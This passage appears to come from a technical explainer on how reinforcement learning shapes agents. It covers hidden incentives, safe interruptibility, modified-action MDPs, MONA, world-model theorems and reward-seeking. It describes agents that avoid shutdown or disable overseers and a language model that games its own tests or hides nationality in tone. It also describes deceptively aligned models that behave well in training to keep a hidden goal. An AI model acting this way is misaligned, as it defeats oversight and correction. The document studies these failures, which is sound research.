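Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. Since the discount factor is 0, the agent should defect.

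Plain gradient descent passed the supervised test, and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, passed the dilemma. REINFORCE passed because the effect of the previous action averages out of the update, as it did in the calculation for the button.

Population-based training often failed both tests. This method trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It failed more often with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which make replacements more frequent.

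Selection over longer periods partly explains why population-based training can produce cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced its copying step with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step.

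This is probably because a learner's current policy is correlated with the state its earlier actions produced. Suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection copies its policy to another learner. Two steps later, both defectors are playing against their own earlier defections and earn −0.5, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators. Each comparison covers only one step, but the rewards in that step depend on what the learner did before.

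### Why Q-learning can fail

Q-learning estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate is the average reward that followed the action. In the dilemma, defecting gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating, whichever action came before, so defecting should have the higher average.

The average rewards for cooperating and defecting can fail to isolate the effect of a single choice because the agent's policy changes as it learns. In the experiment, the agent picked the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time. While it favours cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. If the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches, and most of its defections then follow other defections and earn −0.5. This lowers the estimate for defecting until the agent switches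 back. The two averages therefore come largely from different periods and compare a habit of cooperating with a habit of defecting.

In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning cooperated most of the time. Its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed close to −0.07, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. The agent failed in this way only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set the initial state to "cooperated"; otherwise it always learned to defect. The failure also depends on the agent being unable to observe its previous action. If it could, it would keep separate estimates for after cooperating and after defecting, and defecting would be ahead by 0.5 in both cases.

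### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up immediate reward, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. A learner that pressed the button would receive the 1 and another learner would receive the penalty, so selection would no longer favour refraining.

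The method reduced unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

Context swapping didn't help in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it produced larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

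Swapping had no clear effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart as their users change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor in another. Swapping relies on the copies staying similar enough for one policy to suit them all, which is easy to arrange in a two-action game but harder when each learner gradually changes its own environment.

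### Learning as if interruptions did not happen

Algorithms also differ in how they respond when a person intervenes during training. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for learners that people can interrupt without teaching them to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. The reward function is correct, but the robot may learn to stay indoors because going out so often ends in a shutdown.

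A two-state MDP shows how this happens. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in state 1.

| State | Action | Reward | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, which leads to state 2 | 1 | None |
| 1 | $b$, which stays in state 1 | 0.9 | None |
| 2 | $a$ | 1 | With probability $\theta$, a person forces the agent to take $b$ |
| 2 | $b$ | 0 | None |

Without interruptions, the best policy always takes $a$ and has a return of 2. If $\theta$ is at least one half, that policy's return falls to 1.75 or less, while staying in state 1 earns $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore avoid the state where people interrupt it.

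Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both adjust their estimates by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma X\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $X$ is the estimated value of continuing from the next state $s'$. Q-learning sets $X$ to $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the value of the best action there. Sarsa sets it to the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

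When a person forces the agent to take $b$ in state 2, Sarsa uses the low value of $b$, which lowers its estimate for going to state 2. Q-learning uses the value of $a$, as if the interruption hadn't happened. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update is changed slightly to sample the next action from the agent's own policy, even when a person imposed a different one.

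The proofs assume a finite MDP in which the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, so people can't interrupt it every time from the outset. The probability of an interruption may approach 1, but only slowly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, including REINFORCE, can easily gain the same property.

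### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

An interruption is one way in which an agent can choose one action and carry out another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem by adding one part to an MDP:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a modified-action MDP, it can represent a safety filter, a damaged motor or an overseer who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

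Suppose an agent can leave with a reward of 1 or enter a room. In the room, action A gives a reward of 3 and action B gives 2. An overseer dislikes A and, 95% of the time, replaces it with waiting, which gives no reward. The episode then ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. Langlois and Everitt's results imply that the agent learns one of three policies, depending on the algorithm.

| Algorithm | Allows for overrides of later actions? | Allows for overrides of the present action? | Policy it settles on | Actual expected return |
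|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Enter and choose A | 0.135 |
| Sarsa, with the next action sampled from the policy | No | No | Enter and choose A | 0.135 |
| Sarsa, with the next action actually executed | Yes | No | Leave | 1 |
| Direct maximisation of reward | Yes | Yes | Enter and choose B | 1.8 |

From the rare occasions when the agent executes A, Q-learning learns that A yields 3, and the Q-learning updates contain no term for the overseer. The overseer doesn't affect Q-learning's final estimates in the general case either, because the equation that defines them contains the rewards, the transition function and a maximum over actions, but not $P_A$. This is the same equation as for the unmodified MDP, so it has the same solution. Q-learning reaches that solution if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often, which an overseer who always blocked A would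 prevent.

Standard Sarsa also gives A a value of 3 in the room. But its estimate for entering uses what happens next, which is usually waiting, so it learns to leave. Sarsa therefore accounts for future overrides but ignores any override of the current action. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where no policy satisfies both of Sarsa's conditions. When some policy does satisfy both, Sarsa converges to it.

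Direct maximisation includes evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and favour those with the highest return. Direct maximisation finds the policy with the highest return when the overseer is in place. In the example, that policy chooses the permitted action. In other environments, it could disable the overseer or look harmless under inspection.

Whether a learner ignores interruptions depends on the equation that its algorithm solves. An earlier explanation was that learners ignore interruptions if they are off-policy, meaning that they can learn about one policy while following another. This fits the results for Q-learning, which is off-policy, and Sarsa, which is on-policy. But the version of Sarsa that samples its next action from its own policy is also on-policy, and it converges to the same solution as Q-learning.

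Disregarding modifications also has a drawback. If an action damages a robot trained with Q-learning so that it later fails to carry out its choices, the robot won't learn to avoid the damage. Developers would want the robot to learn about the damage and not about the overseer, but the algorithm treats both as the same kind of modification.

Ordinary policy gradient methods are partly a form of direct maximisation. If they credit each reward to the action the agent chose, an override triggered by choosing A makes A less likely. If the overseer reads the network's weights or tests the policy in a separate simulation, the override depends on the whole policy and not only on the actions in the episode. The usual gradient formula has no term for that dependence, just as it had none for the button's delayed penalty. Selection among whole policies would still favour those that pass the inspection.

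### Optimising one step at a time

If a learning algorithm's horizon affects which policies it finds, developers can shorten the horizon deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undesired gain in another. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In place of the sum of all later rewards, each action maximises

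$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without observing the action's consequences. In the button example, an overseer who foresees the penalty could set $r^A = -10$ for pressing. The agent would then not press the button, even though training optimises one episode at a time.

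Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a causal path runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward the action is chosen to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later states and rewards lie on such paths. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present action, so paths to those rewards create no incentive. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

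They tested the method in three environments, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in the two that used language models.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA-trained model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests in ten runs per method.

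*Deciding on loans.* The same type of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct label every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, a model that didn't use nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit. Its rewritten applications didn't mention nationality, but their tone was more negative for applicants of one nationality. The model trained with MONA averaged roughly 0.4, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

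In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The agent found this trick when it planned over many steps. With one-step optimisation and good approval (MONA), it pushed in a single box, as intended. MONA also removed the trick when training began with a policy that always blocked the camera, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

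The rule against using actual consequences was essential. In another version of the loan task, the first step's approval was calculated by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The rewriting model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

### What short horizons cost

MONA limits an agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled expert players but later proved brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved of it beforehand.

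Two theorems show how MONA's performance depends on the approval term $r^A$. If $r^A$ equals the future return under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future return under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, but it can miss improvements that span several steps, which a longer horizon could find.

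In the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task without an approval reward, or to perform well when approval was very noisy. Longer horizons also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

Planning over a longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct an MDP in which looking one step ahead leads to a return of 91 and looking two steps ahead leads to −91, because the path that is better over two steps ends badly. A shorter horizon isn't always safer either, since a myopic agent could similarly stumble into a hack if its first action happened to bring a high immediate reward. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks. In the coding task, the model could still have written a program that listed the expected answers to its tests.

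In the coding experiment, the model was already good at the problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it explored and learned. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

### Which cases resemble language model training?

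Within an episode, the usual training of language models resembles the ordinary reinforcement learning in these experiments. Methods such as GRPO apply the final score to everything the model wrote in the episode, so a setup move early in a long task gets reinforced if the task ends with a high score. This matters more as episodes grow from single answers into long sequences of tool calls.

Across episodes, the training usually resembles the "plain" algorithms that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests. Each episode starts from a stored prompt or a reset environment, so actions generally have no delayed penalty or benefit in later episodes for the policy to exploit. Resets can be incomplete, for example if files or a memory store persist between tasks, but updates based on each episode's own score still don't systematically favour giving up score now to gain more in later episodes. That would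 change if developers scored a series of linked tasks together, because the whole series would then be one episode.

The results on interruptions carry over less well to policy gradient training, where the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't apply. If a filter blocks some of an agent's commands during training and the blocked tasks score poorly, policy gradient updates will discourage whatever led to the block and reinforce any way around it that the agent discovers. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted episodes out of the training data can introduce a bias of its own.

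Developers also select between runs. They compare versions of a model, abandon some, and build on others, like a slow, informal version of the outer loop in population-based training. The comparison is imperfect because the populations are small, and selection can only keep what some run produced. If one candidate in 1,000 would refrain from pressing the button, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing one. Developers also tend to test candidates on fresh tasks, so a candidate's score doesn't include the delayed effects of what it did in training.

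The resemblance is closer when developers judge a model by weeks of use, because a model that changes what its users expect, or which users stay, affects its own later scores, much like the simulated news recommender. If developers choose the version with the best long-term scores and train the next model from it or on its outputs, they can favour such effects over several generations, even if each gradient update covers only one conversation.

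## What must a policy contain to do well across many tasks?

Developers who keep only the systems that do well on many tasks may also be selecting for internal structure, such as a model of how the world responds to actions. Theorists try to prove such claims with selection theorems. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) uses this term for results about what structure a system will have if it survives a given kind of selection, such as natural selection, market competition or machine learning. The structure includes the system's parts (such as a world model or a goal), what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Most selection theorems address only a small part of this structure.

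A selection theorem can prove that every system with a high enough score has some property, without describing the selection process. In the five-cell task, for example, every policy with the highest return from cell 3 goes left in cells 2 and 3, whichever algorithm produced it. A given algorithm may still fail to find such a policy.

### Goals in place of a reward

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition function. Their environment is a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without a reward function or discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

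The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is achieved by completing any one of several sequential goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

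The policy receives the goal as an input, along with the history so far. Its failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ up to a certain depth,

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

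Suppose we remove the cheese from the row of five cells and make the floor slippery, so that each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. We don't know this probability, but we can give the agent goals and watch its first action. For a number $k$ between 0 and 10, we offer it two options:

- Start by going left. Then, out of the next ten times it tries to go right from cell 3, it must reach cell 4 at most $k$ times.
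- Start by going right. Then it must reach cell 4 more than $k$ times out of ten.

After its first action, the agent can't affect the odds. It can only keep returning to cell 3 and trying again. Its best first action therefore depends on which result is more likely.

| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ successes | Probability of more than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
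| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at $k = 7$, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, because a 0.35 chance of success is still more than half as good as a 0.65 chance. Our estimate would then be between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

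Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, with two steps for each attempt and one for the first action. For goals of depth up to $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives this limit when the true probability is 0.7.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
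|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that fails often reveals the probability accurately if its goals are long enough. If the probability is 0.7, the share of successes in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly be close to 0.7, so an agent that bet on a very different share would almost always fail.

Rare transitions are an exception. If the true probability is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 201 with a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the probability. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about that transition, even if it leads to a disaster.

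### Why a myopic agent escapes the theorem

Suppose every goal concerns only the next state. If we ask an optimal agent in cell 3 to be in cell 4 at the next step, it goes right. We can infer that going right is at least as likely to work as going left, but the agent would make the same choice whether going right worked 70% of the time or 1%.

Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such choices to bound even one transition probability. They consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices fits any probability between 0 and 1. The longer goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare the number of successes with a fixed number, instead of comparing one action with another.

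A policy that is optimal for a single reward function also reveals little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much we learn about an unknown environment from its optimal deterministic policy. If all environments were equally likely beforehand, we learn $|S| \log_2 |A|$ bits, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The slippery row has 32 deterministic policies, each optimal in 1/32 of the possible environments, so we learn five bits. We learn the same amount for any reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits.

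### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They varied the agents' random experience from 500 to 10,000 steps and trained ten agents for each amount. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and goals of depth 200 or more.

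Experience affected the error more than depth did. For agents with 500 steps of experience, raising the depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, because their knowledge of the environment was poor.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent has, but doesn't test whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce one.

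### New goals and new environments

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment. The paper represents the environment as a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables directly affect others. It proves that an agent must have learned this causal structure if it keeps its regret low under a wide enough range of interventions, or outside changes to the variables. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition. To keep its utility high despite such changes, the agent must respond to whatever directly affects its utility, then to whatever affects those things, and so on back through the network.

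This setting is closer to regret-based training, which seeks low regret in every level. In the 2025 theorem, the environment stays fixed and only the goal changes, so the agent needs to know less. Suppose the state records whether it is raining and whether the ground is wet. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is to follow each action, even if it doesn't know whether rain makes the ground wet or wet ground makes it rain. It does need to know which causes which if someone starts wetting the ground with a hose.

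Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent slips while going right, for instance, we can't tell from the probabilities whether it would also have slipped going left.

### Weaker assumptions

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise, an agent could choose its first action by coin toss. It would succeed half the time whatever the transition probability was, which is always at least half the best policy's success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about that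 probability.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal offers just two options, such as succeeding on all $r$ attempts or failing on all $s$ attempts. The estimation error then shrinks roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The extension to partial observability exposes a weakness in the original argument. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random. It needs to know about the environment only to choose that first action. The goals also refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If all states looked the same and the goals referred only to what the agent observed, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities.

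Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. He treats each goal as a bet with two sides. If one side wins with probability 0.75, an agent whose success rate is 10% below the best possible puts at most 15% probability on the wrong side. Part of the resulting limit on the average error in the transition probabilities shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the rest is at least as large as the average regret. Goals with more attempts therefore don't guarantee an accurate model unless the average regret is also low.

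Nayebi's approach also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot must bet on whether a door will open. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the robot pressed a switch earlier and 0.1 if it didn't, and the door looks the same either way. A robot that doesn't remember must bet the same way in both cases. If the cases are equally common, its average regret is at least 44%, so any robot with lower regret must remember something about the switch.

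Simple bets on what the agent will observe don't reveal exact probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi recovers the probability by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known odds. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead reset the environment so that they can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly.

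### Is the world model inside the agent?

Researchers use "world model" in several senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy that only outputs actions can count as containing one implicitly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines the term more strictly, as an internal model that an agent uses to infer the current situation, imagine what could happen next and evaluate possible actions. The theorems establish a world model only in the first sense.

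We could recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that has no mechanism for predicting the next state or comparing plans. Suppose the agent has a lookup table of first actions for the goals in the proof. For the slippery row, the table would need 500 entries: ten values of $k$ for each of the 50 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that looked up its first action and then moved at random would do as well as possible on all of these goals, and its first actions would be enough to recover the probabilities.

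A table of answers becomes impractical if the agent must handle every goal up to a given depth, because the number of goals grows very quickly with depth. An agent with limited memory would probably have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This argument for an internal model is reasonable, but it depends on how the agent stores and computes its policy, which the theorem does not specify.

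Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. They criticise an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, for counting a policy as a model of its environment even if it always takes the same action. Their own result is more informative because it recovers transition probabilities. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal explainer of the 2026 work on mutual information, cautions that finding information in an agent's actions is "a long way from" showing that the agent has an internal world model. Showing that requires evidence from inside the system, for example from changing a network's internal representation of the state and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

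### How much competence do the theorems require?

Few training tasks resemble the goals in the proof, which require an agent to repeat a particular transition hundreds of times and bet on the number of successes. An agent could be good at useful tasks but bad at estimating such odds, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Nayebi stresses that selection favours only the distinctions that the tasks test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly treats language models as partial world models, because using them as full world models has limits.

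The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other also rules out permanent changes. The doorway example from the discussion of shutdown doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent can't leave the shutdown state or return to the doorway. Real tasks in which an agent can destroy something irreplaceable don't meet it either.

Within these limits, the theorem applies even to model-free training, which learns a policy without explicitly learning transition probabilities. If such training produces an agent as general as the theorem requires, it must have extracted the information about those probabilities anyway. Developers who want an agent this general therefore can't use model-free training to avoid the difficulty of modelling a complex environment, as they sometimes hope to.

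### Why a world model doesn't reveal the agent's goal

Richens and colleagues hope that people could use a recovered world model to check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than people do. Such a model would help predict the results of a plan, but not which plan an agent would choose. One agent could use an accurate model of the five cells to reach the cheese, and another could use the same model to reach cell 1 wherever the cheese was.

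The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues the goals we give it. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The theorem derives the model from a policy and a goal, so if we are wrong about the goal, we may get the wrong model. Suppose an agent in the slippery row likes to start by going right, whatever we ask. It would choose "more than $k$" every time, and we would estimate that moves to the right always succeed. An agent that pursued our goals but wrongly believed the floor wasn't slippery would make the same choices for every $k$ below 10.

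## Does a policy selected for reward come to aim at reward?

How well a trained policy performs doesn't show what it is aiming for. Training favours whatever brings high reward, so the policy may be a reward-seeker, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring high training reward. But a policy can also earn high reward without considering reward at all. In the five-cell task, a policy that aims for the cheese makes the same moves as one that aims for reward, as long as the cheese is what earns reward.

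### Reward as a cause of updates

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy trained with reward may not aim at reward. In a policy gradient method, reward only scales each update, and the computations that the update strengthens may be unrelated to reward. Textbooks on reinforcement learning often say that an agent's aim is to maximise reward, which Turner argues confuses what training does with what the trained policy aims at.

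Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each update strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as how to spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot could press the button itself if it later learned that the button causes the updates, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of updates. A robot that aims to put rubbish away also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons and ignore rubbish.

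Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Some people seem to be like this, and Turner expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent. But Turner argues that reward won't usually be their main motive, and that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning implies that it will be.

The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically require the learner to try every action in every state, or to know the results in advance. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A real agent may therefore never discover that it could take control of its own reward.

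### Why training barely reinforces rare actions

A policy with two actions shows how much depends on exploration. Let the actions $a$ and $b$ bring rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, and let a single softmax parameter $\theta$ set the probability $p$ of choosing $b$, as in the button example. The average push towards $b$ is then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_b - r_a).$$

In the table, $b$ brings 1 more reward than $a$, and the step size is 0.1. The third column gives the number of updates with exact gradients.

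| Starting probability of $b$ | Average push towards $b$ | Updates until $b$ reaches 50% | Chance of never trying $b$ in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 130 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1,080 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 10,100 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 10 million | 99% |

In the bottom row, the average push is tiny because the policy tries $b$ only once in a million episodes. A larger reward helps less than one might expect. If $b$ brought 1,000 more reward than $a$, the average push would still be only 0.001, or 1/250 of the push in an even choice with a reward difference of 1. (If the policy did happen to try $b$, that one episode could cause a large update. Most runs of ordinary length would never include such an episode.)

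By the same arithmetic, reward-seeking is more likely in language models than in Turner's robot, because these models have read about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. If a model considers in 1% of episodes what the grader will check, and this raises its score, training pushes it towards doing so about 10,000 times more strongly than in the bottom row.

Turner has since accepted this point and no longer endorses, for language models, the earlier argument that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that tries to control the reward signal for its own sake. By this standard, a model that writes a program listing the expected answers to its tests hasn't given enough evidence of reward optimisation, because it may just have found an unintended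 way to complete the task.

### Does selection favour reward-seeking anyway?

Training still favours policies that behave as if they were seeking reward, whatever they are computing. Turner responds that evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people don't mainly aim to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as earning reward.

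A more specific argument for reward-seeking is that it works on many tasks. Suppose a policy faces 100 tasks, and its log-odds of taking the rewarded action in each are the sum of a parameter specific to that task and a parameter shared by all of them. Training once on every task pushes each specific parameter once and the shared parameter 100 times. On a new task, only the shared parameter has already been trained. A general tendency can therefore grow faster than task-specific habits.

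That shared parameter might represent seeking reward, but it might equally represent following the developers' intentions. Suppose the two call for the same action on 90 of 100 tasks, but on the other ten a faulty check rewards an action the developers didn't intend. If every update is the same size, training strengthens reward-seeking 100 times. It strengthens following intentions 90 times and weakens it ten times, for a net of 80.

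Reward-seeking therefore has an advantage when rewards are faulty, which disappears if the checks are never faulty. The advantage may not be decisive, because a model that starts with a much stronger tendency to follow intentions could still be dominated by that tendency after limited training. Turner similarly argues that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen reward-based thinking, but also favours agents that simply value the activities that earn reward.

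### Behaving well to protect another goal

A model could also seek high reward in training solely to protect a different goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 as deceptive alignment, and the button example was meant to represent it. Mark Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) compares such a model to a student at an etiquette school who cares only about eating sweets. Being punished for eating them would gradually weaken the student's taste for them, so the student behaves perfectly until graduation and then goes back to eating sweets.

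This strategy makes sense only if the model's goal covers what happens after the current episode. Suppose the model can gain 1 by pursuing its goal now, or behave well and gain 10 after deployment if the goal survives. If good behaviour preserves the goal with probability $q$, and misbehaviour is certain to remove it, behaving well is better when $10q > 1$, or $q > 0.1$. A myopic model would take the immediate gain, as would one that couldn't predict that training might remove its goal.

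If the strategy works perfectly, a deceptive model takes the same actions in training as an honest one, so the two tie on return.

Mark Xu's first argument for expecting deception is a counting argument. A powerful model could score perfectly for any of three reasons, which he illustrates with a religious analogy from Buck Shlegeris:

| Type of model | Reason for good behaviour | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
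| Internally aligned | Its own goal is exactly the training objective | Jesus, who wants what God wants |
| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the objective is and follow it | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible and obeys it |
| Deceptively aligned | Good behaviour helps it achieve some other goal | Blaise Pascal, who obeys God in order to reach heaven |

Very few goals match the training objective or reliably point to it. But a model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well while developers can still change it. Most models that score perfectly would therefore be deceptive, so one chosen at random probably would be too.

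Real training doesn't choose models at random, so Mark Xu also considers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of updating a network in small steps. If a model's goal already agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% provide pressure to improve it, and progress on the goal slows about a hundredfold. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works, so it may understand enough to deceive before its goal matches the intended one.

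He illustrates this race with four quantities that rise from 0 towards 1: knowledge of the environment, agreement between the model's goal and the training objective, the accuracy of any internal pointer to that objective, and general ability. In his example, the model becomes capable of deception at step 125, long before its goal matches the training objective. The goal then stops improving, because a better one would no longer raise the model's score.

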